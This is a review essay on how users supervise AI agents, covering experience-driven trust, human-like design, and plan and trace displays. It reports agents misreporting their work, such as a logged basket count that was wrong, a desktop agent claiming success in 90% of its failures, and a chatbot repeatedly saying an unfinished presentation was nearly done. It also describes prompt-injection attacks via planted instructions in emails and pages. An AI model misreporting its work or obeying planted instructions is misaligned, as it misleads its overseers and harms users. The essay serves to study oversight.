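In its February 2026 analysis, Anthropic compared people who had completed different numbers of sessions. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent run without any approval requests in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from about 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

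The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the analysis appeared averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, and many people it disappointed had probably stopped using it. Anthropic also acknowledges that some of the rise in automatic approval may be due to users changing a default setting, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

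### Better-aimed supervision or less checking?

If Anthropic is right, experienced users have learned where the agent fails and save their attention for those places. But they may have stopped checking what it does, in which case some of its errors will have to be repaired later. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical, pointing out that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

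Switching off approval requests would increase interruptions even if users learned nothing, because people who approve each step can refuse an action and have less need to interrupt. But this probably explains only part of the increase. Suppose sessions with and without automatic approval have the same number of turns, and users interrupt each kind at a fixed rate. Raising the share of automatic sessions from 20% to 40% would then increase interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns only if users interrupted 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others, which is a very large gap.

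The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because users already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users mostly added corrections, that would support Anthropic's interpretation much better than the total does.

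The number of interventions is a poor measure of supervision. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise in interventions among its customers as encouraging. It could be right about both, but then a change in the number of interventions can't by itself show that people are supervising well.

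Other records of coding work also fit both explanations. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. When the agent wrote practically all the code, users kept 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% when they also wrote some themselves. The researchers note that this could mean better work or less scrutiny. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the first kind of session and 0.15 in the second, which points towards less scrutiny, although the people and projects may also have differed. But in both kinds of session, users objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts, so they had not stopped paying attention.

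*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents proposed to open-source projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The proposals did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period.

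Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, largely because reviewers commented less over time. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, which they would need to distinguish the two explanations.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Those who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use safeguards. This gives more reason for concern, because if they were supervising agents more selectively, they might have reviewed the remaining approval requests more closely or used more safeguards.

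The survey also shows that developers had not settled on a common view of which activities are safe to leave to agents. Differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. Developers may have learned different lessons from their own projects, and those differences would be part of the remaining 70.3%, along with measurement error.

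People's own accounts also vary. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and quotes one who had worked "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier. Another reported spending more time checking whether code was correct, secure and easy to maintain.

To settle the question, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and find out what happened to the work they accepted. The two explanations predict different results when people use the same agent on tasks of similar difficulty.

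| As users gain experience | If supervision is better aimed | If users check less |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught before accepting the work | As many or more | Fewer |
| Checks | Concentrated where the agent fails | Fewer everywhere |
| Later repairs to accepted work | As many or fewer | More |

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found no evidence that agents' code needed more defect fixes than code written by people. Code that agents wrote under human supervision appeared to last longer than human code, but the difference was not significant under one way of counting. A line of code can last because it works or because nobody has looked at it again. The comparison doesn't separate new users from experienced ones, so it can't show whether people get better at supervising agents.

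### Knowing the agent and knowing the work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and rated how much the user knew about the task. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice when it handles a case wrongly.

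Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. After something visibly went wrong, the success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Working in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

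These results suggest that users handle problems better when they understand the work, but don't show that people gain that understanding by using an agent. Anthropic rated users' knowledge of the task, not their months of practice with Claude Code. Dissanayake and colleagues asked about both programming skill and practice, and found a benefit only from skill.

The expertise ratings also overlap with the outcomes. The model based the ratings partly on what users asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so people who supervised well were more likely to count as experts. Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the code afterwards either, so a billing script that passes its tests but ignores refunds could count as a verified success.

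### How quickly beliefs change

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) directly measured how people's beliefs respond to experience. In the study, 240 US adults worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks of ten questions each: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures, and varied the order of the tasks.

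For each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next question right. The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a belief should change in response to new evidence. That amount depends on how firmly someone holds the belief to begin with, so they measured this by asking participants in advance how one correct or incorrect answer would change their estimate.

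Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have. Suppose someone starts out thinking the assistant is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it answer seven of ten questions correctly. It then gets only three of the next ten right. Under Bayes' rule, they should now think it is right 50% of the time, because the combined record is 10 out of 20. Someone who moves half as far would still put it at 60%, twice the assistant's true accuracy of 30%.

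Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting estimate about 3 to 4 points higher on the next. Participants acted on these beliefs and were more likely to hand over a question when they thought the assistant would get it right.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as a departure from rational updating. This seems too strict, because participants knew they were using the same assistant and could not have known that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each task. Good work on one task is often some evidence about another, but it can be misleading with AI systems. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system that is very good on average can still have weak spots that are hard to predict. A traveller whose agent has booked six good trips may therefore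 trust it too much with an expense claim.

Experience teaches people about AI mistakes they can see. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) confirmed that people used AI less after seeing more errors. Both experiments concern AI answers rather than long agent tasks. Biswas and colleagues also gave participants the correct answer every time, which is clearer feedback than most users of agents usually get.

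Practice can make users more certain of a wrong belief when they miss some of the agent's errors. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong and the user catches 39% of the errors, the share that participants caught in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The user sees about 8 failures and counts the other 92 results as successes. Even someone who followed Bayes' rule perfectly would come to believe that the agent is right 92% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, and would grow more certain of the 92% with more tasks.

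### Common mistakes and rare attacks

Silent errors distort what users learn about mistakes, but attacks may be so rare that most users have nothing to learn from. If an agent makes a mistake in one task in 20, the chance of meeting none in 200 tasks is about 1 in 28,500. If one task in 10,000 carries an attack, the chance of meeting none is

(1 − 1/10,000)^200 ≈ 98%.

Users can therefore learn very little from a long run without an attack. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that attacks occur once in 1,000 tasks or once in 10,000. By Bayes' rule, 200 tasks without an attack should raise the user's probability for the lower rate from 50% to only about 54%, so a user who feels much safer by then has drawn too strong a conclusion.

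The few users who encounter an attack may never find out. If 1,000 people each gave an agent 200 tasks, about 20 would encounter at least one attack. If each of those 20 encountered a single successful attack and detected it at the 8.6% rate of HAT-Lab participants who saw only the one-time notice, fewer than two would learn from it. The rest of the 20 would remember the task as one that went well.

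Even when users notice a failure, it may not help for long. In HAT-Lab, participants who reported earlier bad experiences with AI, or weren't sure whether they had had any, noticed 9.5% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for those who reported none. In the programming experiment, participants were more alert after a visible failure, but this seemed to wear off after a single correct task.

People can also learn from attacks on others, but their awareness may be only nominal, meaning that it doesn't make them more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Knowing about incidents probably didn't cause the carelessness. Developers who use agents heavily may both hear about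 more incidents and approve more actions without close review, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Attackers also make an agent's past results a poor predictor of its future ones. An agent that often misreads long email threads will probably keep misreading them about as often, whatever the user is doing. But an attacker can wait until many people have given their agents access to payments, or plant instructions on a page that agents read when users are busiest. Users may be least prepared after a long run of good results, so an attack may face less scrutiny in a user's 750th session than in the tenth. Approval requests get less attention even within a single session, since Anthropic found that testers missed dangerous commands more often as sessions went on.

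### When a new model arrives

Even accurate knowledge of an agent's common mistakes becomes outdated when the agent changes. Anthropic's study of expertise found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. People may have started using the agent for different work, but better models probably explain some of the drop.

Long experience with an agent can make it harder for users to adjust when the agent changes. Suppose an agent has completed 160 of 200 tasks correctly, or 80%, before the developer replaces the model. If the new model gets 19 of the next 20 right, a user who averages all 220 results will believe the agent is right 81% of the time, when its recent record is 95%, and will check its work too much. If the new model gets only 12 right, the same user will believe 78%, when the recent record is 60%, and will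 check too little. Someone with no earlier experience of the agent would recognize the new model's accuracy sooner in either case.

What users learn about one agent's resistance to manipulation carries over just as poorly to other agents. In the July 2026 tests of coding agents, attacks succeeded between zero and 19% of the time, depending on the model and settings. A user who had safely used one agent for years would therefore know little about how well another resists attacks, even if both write equally good code. Anthropic's February figures are also dated, because many new users now start with automated review and may form different habits.

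Users can update their beliefs faster by trying a new model on old work. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 users of coding agents each used three agents to replay part of one of their own sessions, while a simulated user gave instructions in their place. Fifteen said they learned something new about the agents. The most common lesson, mentioned by 12, was that a smaller and cheaper model would have been good enough. They hadn't learned this from ordinary use because it showed them only what their chosen agent did.

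Such a comparison could also show whether a new model repeats the old one's mistakes, if the user knows what they were. A traveller could replay the conference booking and see whether the agent now reads the organisers' second email. But if the original emails contained no planted instructions, the replay would not test how the new model handles an attack.

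## Does human-like behaviour raise trust in agents?

Users judge an agent by its manner as well as its results. It may have a name, speak in the first person, praise a question or apologise for a mistake, though none of this affects how well it does a task such as booking a flight. Designers and ethicists have long assumed that such behaviour makes people trust machines more. Recent experiments with chatbots give this assumption only patchy support, and very few studies have tested it on agents that take actions for users.

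### How manner could pass for evidence

The usual explanation, known as "computers as social actors", is that people apply social rules to anything that behaves a little like a person. These rules work well between people because a colleague who reports being nearly finished has usually looked at the work, and one who apologises usually means to do better. An agent can say the same things without having checked the work or intending to improve. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a business owner who asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. The chatbot agreed, said several times that the work was almost done, and failed ten hours before the meeting.

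Fluent writing can mislead in a similar way. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that easy-to-read text tends to seem more credible, whatever its content. Fluency was once a fair clue to quality, because early machine translation was often awkward when it was wrong, but current models write smoothly whether they are right or wrong.

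Under the checking rule, a user who underestimates an agent's error rate may skip checks that are worth making. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of making a wrong booking that would cost a traveller $200, and a glance that costs $3 catches 40% of such errors. The glance saves $4 on average, so it is worth making. If the agent's careful tone lowers the traveller's estimate of that chance to 2%, the glance seems to save only $1.60, and the traveller skips it.

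Much of the early evidence came from studies of vehicles and robots. Mao and colleagues cite an experiment by Waytz and others in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features, and a study by Natarajan and Gombolay in which human-likeness was among the strongest predictors of trust in a robot. Researchers later reported similar results for chatbots.

### Ability and goodwill

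A friendly manner could make users more confident that an agent can do the job, or that it is on their side. Ability is what matters for mistakes, as the missed email from the conference organisers showed.

A loyal agent can still be tricked into working against its user, so intentions matter less for manipulation than they seem to. A devoted secretary may pay a fraudster who imitates the boss because the secretary wants to be helpful. An agent that obeys a planted note may likewise be treating it as the user's wish. Protecting the user requires the much narrower ability to tell the user's instructions from other text, together with limits on what the agent can access.

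One musician interviewed by Beacock and colleagues said of her chatbot, "It feels like the AI is invested in my growth." Even if an email agent were invested in her growth, she could not infer from that what a stranger's message could make it do.

### More human-like, but no more trusted

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of the general claim, two experiments with 3,500 people in total. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries, including Nigeria, Indonesia, Germany and Japan, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious.

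The question itself probably accounts for much of the second figure. When participants described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32.1% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5% the speed of its replies, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

The second experiment varied how human-like the chatbot was for 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Some versions had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, an informal tone and an uneven reply speed. Some showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. Others had both sets of features or neither. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

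Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with a game as well as a questionnaire. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the AI. The game tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. Someone who sent all 100 could get back between 0 and 300 points.

Participants rated the most human-like version of the chatbot 0.39 higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the least human-like version, and sent it more messages. They did not entrust it with more points. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the data were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as 0.2 standard deviations. Stated trust did not rise overall, nor did ratings of the chatbot's competence or intelligence.

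The average may hide differences between countries. Brazilian participants reported more trust in human-like versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with a human-like appearance but no added warmth. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because there were only about 100 people per version in each country.

The game is also an odd model of delegation. Its instructions described the AI as trying to maximise its own points, and this direct information about its intentions could easily outweigh a pleasant tone. People who install an agent get no such warning. The game concerned whether the AI would share, whereas a traveller needs an agent to get the date right. The unchanged competence ratings are more useful for judging that kind of trust, although they are only self-reports.

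### Why the chain of correlations breaks

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied financial advice, where more is at stake. They had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. They randomly gave the chatbot a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code, and a chatty or machine-like style. Participants then rated how human it seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky its recommendation was.

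Earlier studies had linked human-likeness with more trust, and trust with lower perceived risk. Reani and colleagues reasoned "by transitivity" that human-likeness should therefore lower perceived risk, but those two correlations don't guarantee the third. A chatty adviser may make an investment look safer by seeming more capable, but also riskier by seeming more like a salesman. The earlier correlations don't show which effect is larger.

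If the two known correlations are *a* and *b*, the third can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Two correlations, a and b, determine whether the third is positive or negative only when a² + b² exceeds 1. The correlations in the study were much too weak to meet this condition.

| Correlation with | Trust in ability | Trust in goodwill | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt human-likeness | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
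| Trust in ability | – | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Trust in goodwill | – | – | 0.08 |

The squares of 0.39 and −0.12 add up to 0.17, and the third correlation could be anything from −0.96 to 0.87. Multiplying the two correlations would predict −0.05, but the actual figure was 0.10, so people who found the adviser more human-like saw slightly more risk. For trust in goodwill, the second link in the chain itself has the opposite sign from the one expected.

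The paper nevertheless concludes that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk through trust. That describes one path in its statistical model, in which human-likeness was associated with more trust in ability, and more trust in ability with lower perceived risk. Apart from that path, human-likeness was associated with higher perceived risk, especially among people who said they knew a lot about finance.

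The random assignment tests cause and effect better than the correlations do, and the photo, name and chatty style made no significant difference to either kind of trust. But they barely changed how human the chatbot seemed. On a seven-point scale, the style added 0.29 points, the photo 0.20 and the name almost nothing. Even if the correlations with trust were entirely causal, 0.29 points would raise trust in ability by about 0.06 points and trust in goodwill by about 0.12, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. A far more human-like adviser might still raise trust, but giving the chatbot a name seems unimportant.

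The correlation could also arise because good work makes a system seem human. Mao and colleagues had 306 people judge translations from a tool with no face, voice or conversation. For simple stories, people who saw more faithful translations rated the tool as more intelligent, more trustworthy and more capable of human-like understanding. For difficult literary prose, more faithful translations did not reliably raise these ratings, apparently because readers could not judge the quality even with the original text beside the translation.

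### Following a chatbot's answer

What people do with an agent's answer matters more than how they rate their trust in it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which answered three of the questions wrongly. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, it named the *Anopheles* mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

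The chatbot's warmth did not change how often participants checked its answers. Some checked regardless of the question and others never did, and their existing trust in chatbots predicted this better than the chatbot's manner. But people with the warm chatbot agreed more often with its wrong answers. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that tone can cause overreliance, and counting checks alone would not have revealed it. Yazan and colleagues suspect that warmth has this effect when people are unsure.

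The same three researchers found no comparable effect in a larger experiment. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve an expert-recommended budget for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget changed their minds, with no detectable difference between warm and neutral versions of the assistant. Trust in the assistant's competence predicted who followed it, but emotional trust did not.

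The scenario had no right answer and participants had nothing to lose, so their changes of mind show influence rather than overreliance. The neutral version also scored above the middle of the scale for warmth. Current models are friendly by default, so these experiments may mostly compare a friendly assistant with a slightly friendlier one. Still, the neutral assistant persuaded more than half of the people who had sided with the experts, so an assistant can evidently persuade people without emojis and praise.

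Familiar language can even reduce people's reliance on a model. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) tested the hypothesis that people accept more suggestions from a model that uses their own sociolect, the way their social group speaks. Yazan and colleagues report that people relied on such models less.

People may also rely on a system without trusting it. An American medical student interviewed by Beacock and colleagues got investment advice from a chatbot that included an invented figure, but he didn't become more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. A friendlier or colder manner would probably have made little difference to him, because he used the chatbot for what it let him do.

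### An agent with a job title

The study closest to a test with agents looked at their place in a company. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers in finance and human resources up to five documents containing errors and 20 minutes to review them. The documents were the same for everyone, but the introduction attributed them to an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

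The label made no significant difference across all the managers, but it did matter among those whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisational charts. In the initial survey, 23% of managers had reported that their companies did this.

| | Result with "AI tool" label, companies that list agents | Change with "AI employee" label, same companies | Change with "AI employee" label, other companies |
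|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Asked for a second review | 50% | +22 points | −3 points |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | 51% | −9 points | +1 point |
| Responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | +8 points | +2 points |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors that managers caught with the share of their flags that were correct. Both shares fell, so the managers had become worse at telling errors from sound work, not just less suspicious.

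Higher trust doesn't seem to be the reason. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles said managers didn't necessarily think the work was good, but felt that checking it was "already not my job". In Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a manager says that when an agent named Kevin makes an error, colleagues ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The question leaves out the person who should have checked the work, and nobody can discipline Kevin. Wiles recommends making a named person answerable for every agent's work, which addresses this more directly than removing the agent's name.

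The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If the 23% also held in the experiment, only about 60 managers in the important subgroup saw each label. The March 2026 draft is also marked as preliminary. The introductions differed in more than the job title. They described the AI tool as something managers had "recently started using", but ALEX-3 as having been on the team for six months, which could suggest a track record. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) publicizes the result as 18% fewer errors found, as if this applied to managers in general.

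### How far the chatbot results carry over

No published experiment appears to have varied the human-like behaviour of an agent that sends, buys or deletes things, and then recorded what users let it do, what they checked and what they stopped. Wiles and colleagues come closest, but the managers in their study reviewed finished documents and never saw an agent at work.

The chatbot findings should apply best when an agent gives advice or reports on what it has done, because the user is again reading text and deciding whether to accept it. Users could accept a warm report of a wrong booking, just as participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers. The findings are a weaker guide to whether users will give an agent permissions, because someone deciding whether to hand over a payment card has far more to lose than a participant answering a quiz, and may have months of the agent's results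 to judge by. All of these studies used text, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that a voice might produce stronger reactions.

None of the experiments included a planted instruction, so it is unknown whether a friendly manner affects how well users notice manipulation. A test could give people a plain or a friendly version of the same AI travel agent, and include some wrong dates and some emails with planted instructions among ordinary bookings. If users of the friendly version missed more wrong dates, they would probably be overrating its ability. If they were more willing to give it access to their whole inbox, they might be assuming that a friendly agent is also protected against manipulation by strangers.

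## Does showing an agent's plans and steps improve users' judgement?

A list of the emails an agent opened might be evidence that it read the right one, while a friendly tone is not. Many agents now display such information on the assumption that seeing how an agent worked helps people judge the result. Experiments support this assumption only under some conditions. In one experiment, a new display made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors.

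### What an interface can show

An interface can show the agent's plan before the work starts. Afterwards, it can show evidence for the result or a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, usually with its comments and screenshots. It can also estimate how reliable the agent is at this kind of task. These displays would reveal different errors by the travel agent.

| Display | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
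|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent intends to cancel Thursday's meeting | It later misreads a date |
| Trace | It opened only one of the organisers' two emails | It assumed that the traveller had no luggage |
| Evidence | The organisers' latest message gives another date | A site it never visited had a cheaper flight |
| Reliability estimate | It often gets long email threads wrong | Whether it got this one wrong |

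It is harder to show users that an agent has been manipulated. If the agent writes its plan before reading anything, the plan can't include a planted instruction that the agent finds later. A trace of the agent's steps could reveal a message to an unknown address, but only if the agent can't edit the trace and the user reads it. An estimate based on ordinary mistakes doesn't account for attacks.

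### Reading an agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a web-browsing agent. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool that shows the agent's plan, screenshots, actions and summaries of those actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

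The researchers first watched people use the existing display. Participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan or take over the browser. Among the attempts that finished, one of nine went wrong for ordering a pizza, five of ten for listing a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve for working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

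Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. Those who read it could still be misled. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. Another participant saw that the agent was using an unofficial website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The researchers then tried three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text linking its claims to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged finished answers, some of them wrong, and could still open the full trace.

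| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The summaries were tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable, and one wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A reasonable process can still include a misread price, and a flowchart leaves out the detail that would show it.

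For the final comparison, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and users could click through to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong. The paper gives accuracy only as percentages, so the counts below are inferred from its other figures.

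| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when participants identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster with the new display but didn't find more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people would otherwise have rejected. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

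The green ticks may explain that confidence. The researchers based their handwritten annotations on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick. This is a realistic problem, since the desktop agent that Kumar and colleagues tested claimed success in 90% of its failures.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. They could browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't make so much effort in everyday life.

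### When a plausible plan is wrong

A plan takes less time to read than a trace, and the user can still change it before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps by having 248 people use an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated everyday tasks. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action during execution, some could do both, and some could do neither.

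Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers had rated three of the plans as faulty and three as sound. These are the results for the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor change the actions.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Faulty | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty | 79% | 78% |
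| Book a television repair | Faulty | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Across all participants who saw the plans but could not edit them, about 13% of judgements of faulty plans and about 13% of judgements of sound ones expressed distrust. Their sensitivity (d′) was about zero, meaning they could not tell faulty plans from sound ones.

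The ratings are a questionable standard for judging trust, though. Trusting the "faulty" credit card plan was reasonable, since it worked 78% of the time. But participants do little better when their trust is judged by results, because most of them also trusted the plans for the currency exchange and the trip to Japan, where the agent almost always failed.

The currency plan shows how a faulty plan can look complete. The user had asked for two transactions, and the plan listed both in a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. A user who compared the plan with the request would find both transactions, and would see the fault only if they remembered a rule from the tutorial about how the agent turned steps into actions. He and colleagues also say the plans' clear, logical structure made them look trustworthy at first glance. One participant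 wrote that "the plans look nice".

The Japan plan was sound, but the agent later chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so even a careful reading of the plan wouldn't have revealed the error. People who could approve or change each action had success rates of 22% to 23%, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't. They had a specific itinerary to compare with their request.

Letting people edit the plan raised the success rate for the currency exchange from zero to between 10% and 13%, because some people split the faulty step in two. But people also damaged plans that had been fine. The agent set the alarm correctly in 89% to 95% of cases when nobody could edit the plan, and in 75% to 82% when people could. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results or made trust more accurate, and people who took part in both stages found the work more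 demanding.

GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than current models, so its failure rates are out of date. Better models write fewer faulty plans, but the remaining faults may be no easier to see. He et al. suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan. In the currency task, the user would have seen two transactions in the text but only one in the list of actions, a mismatch that is much easier to notice than a broken formatting rule.

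### Showing what a result depends on

Spreadsheets have a similar problem because their cells show results and hide the formulas behind them. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. An earlier version highlighted the cells that had changed, but four of its eight testers complained that they couldn't see how the agent had calculated the values. They could click on each cell to find out, but this was impractical over a large range. PISTA therefore shows the formula and its input data beside each step.

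Sixteen people used both PISTA and an ordinary agent. Sabouri and colleagues report that PISTA's users caught errors they would not have found by reviewing the finished sheet. But the user has to be present while the agent works, which removes some of the benefit of delegating. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that following an agent too closely turned him from "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI".

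Even a complete record of the agent's steps leaves out the alternatives it didn't choose. In the aquarium task, the correct price depended on whether the family lived in Washington state, and only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had made an assumption about the family's residence. The price could be wrong for that family even if all the agent's steps were correct.

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of such alternatives with 48 people who knew some statistics. Participants estimated the answer to a research question, saw analysis they believed came from an AI agent, and then estimated the answer again. In one condition they saw a single analysis, which the researchers had chosen because its result was the highest or lowest among a set of defensible analyses. In the other they saw three or nine analyses, with the choices behind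 each.

People who saw several analyses gave the extreme result 0.28 less weight, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it fully). Participants needed to be shown alternatives, because only six named a specific one when asked what they would try next. Showing three analyses seemed to provide most of the benefit of showing nine, although the study was too small to compare them precisely.

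Participants spent about 138 seconds longer with the display and found it more demanding. At the $1 a minute used earlier to value time, that is about $2.30 per result, which could be worth it for an analysis that decides a budget but not for a lunch order. The experiment shows that people were less easily swayed by one analysis, but it doesn't show that their estimates were more accurate, because the questions had no single right answer.

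### Reliability estimates for each kind of task

A user could avoid much of this reading by knowing in advance which tasks the agent gets wrong. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes showing users this before they delegate. The data come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one or declare a tie. Gu sorts the prompts into 30 types of task and calculates how often each model wins within each type. The share of ties serves as a warning that the models' answers are hard to tell apart.

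When a user made a request, the system would identify the type of task and let the user correct that classification. It would then recommend the model with the highest win rate and explain why. If ties were common for that type, it would add a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or a second model to check the work.

Nobody has yet tested the proposal on users. Gu checked only whether the task types helped a statistical model predict which answer people had preferred and how difficult a prompt was. They helped with both, which suggests that performance varies by task type, but doesn't show that people would delegate better if they knew how it varied. Gu acknowledges that a high score could lead to overreliance.

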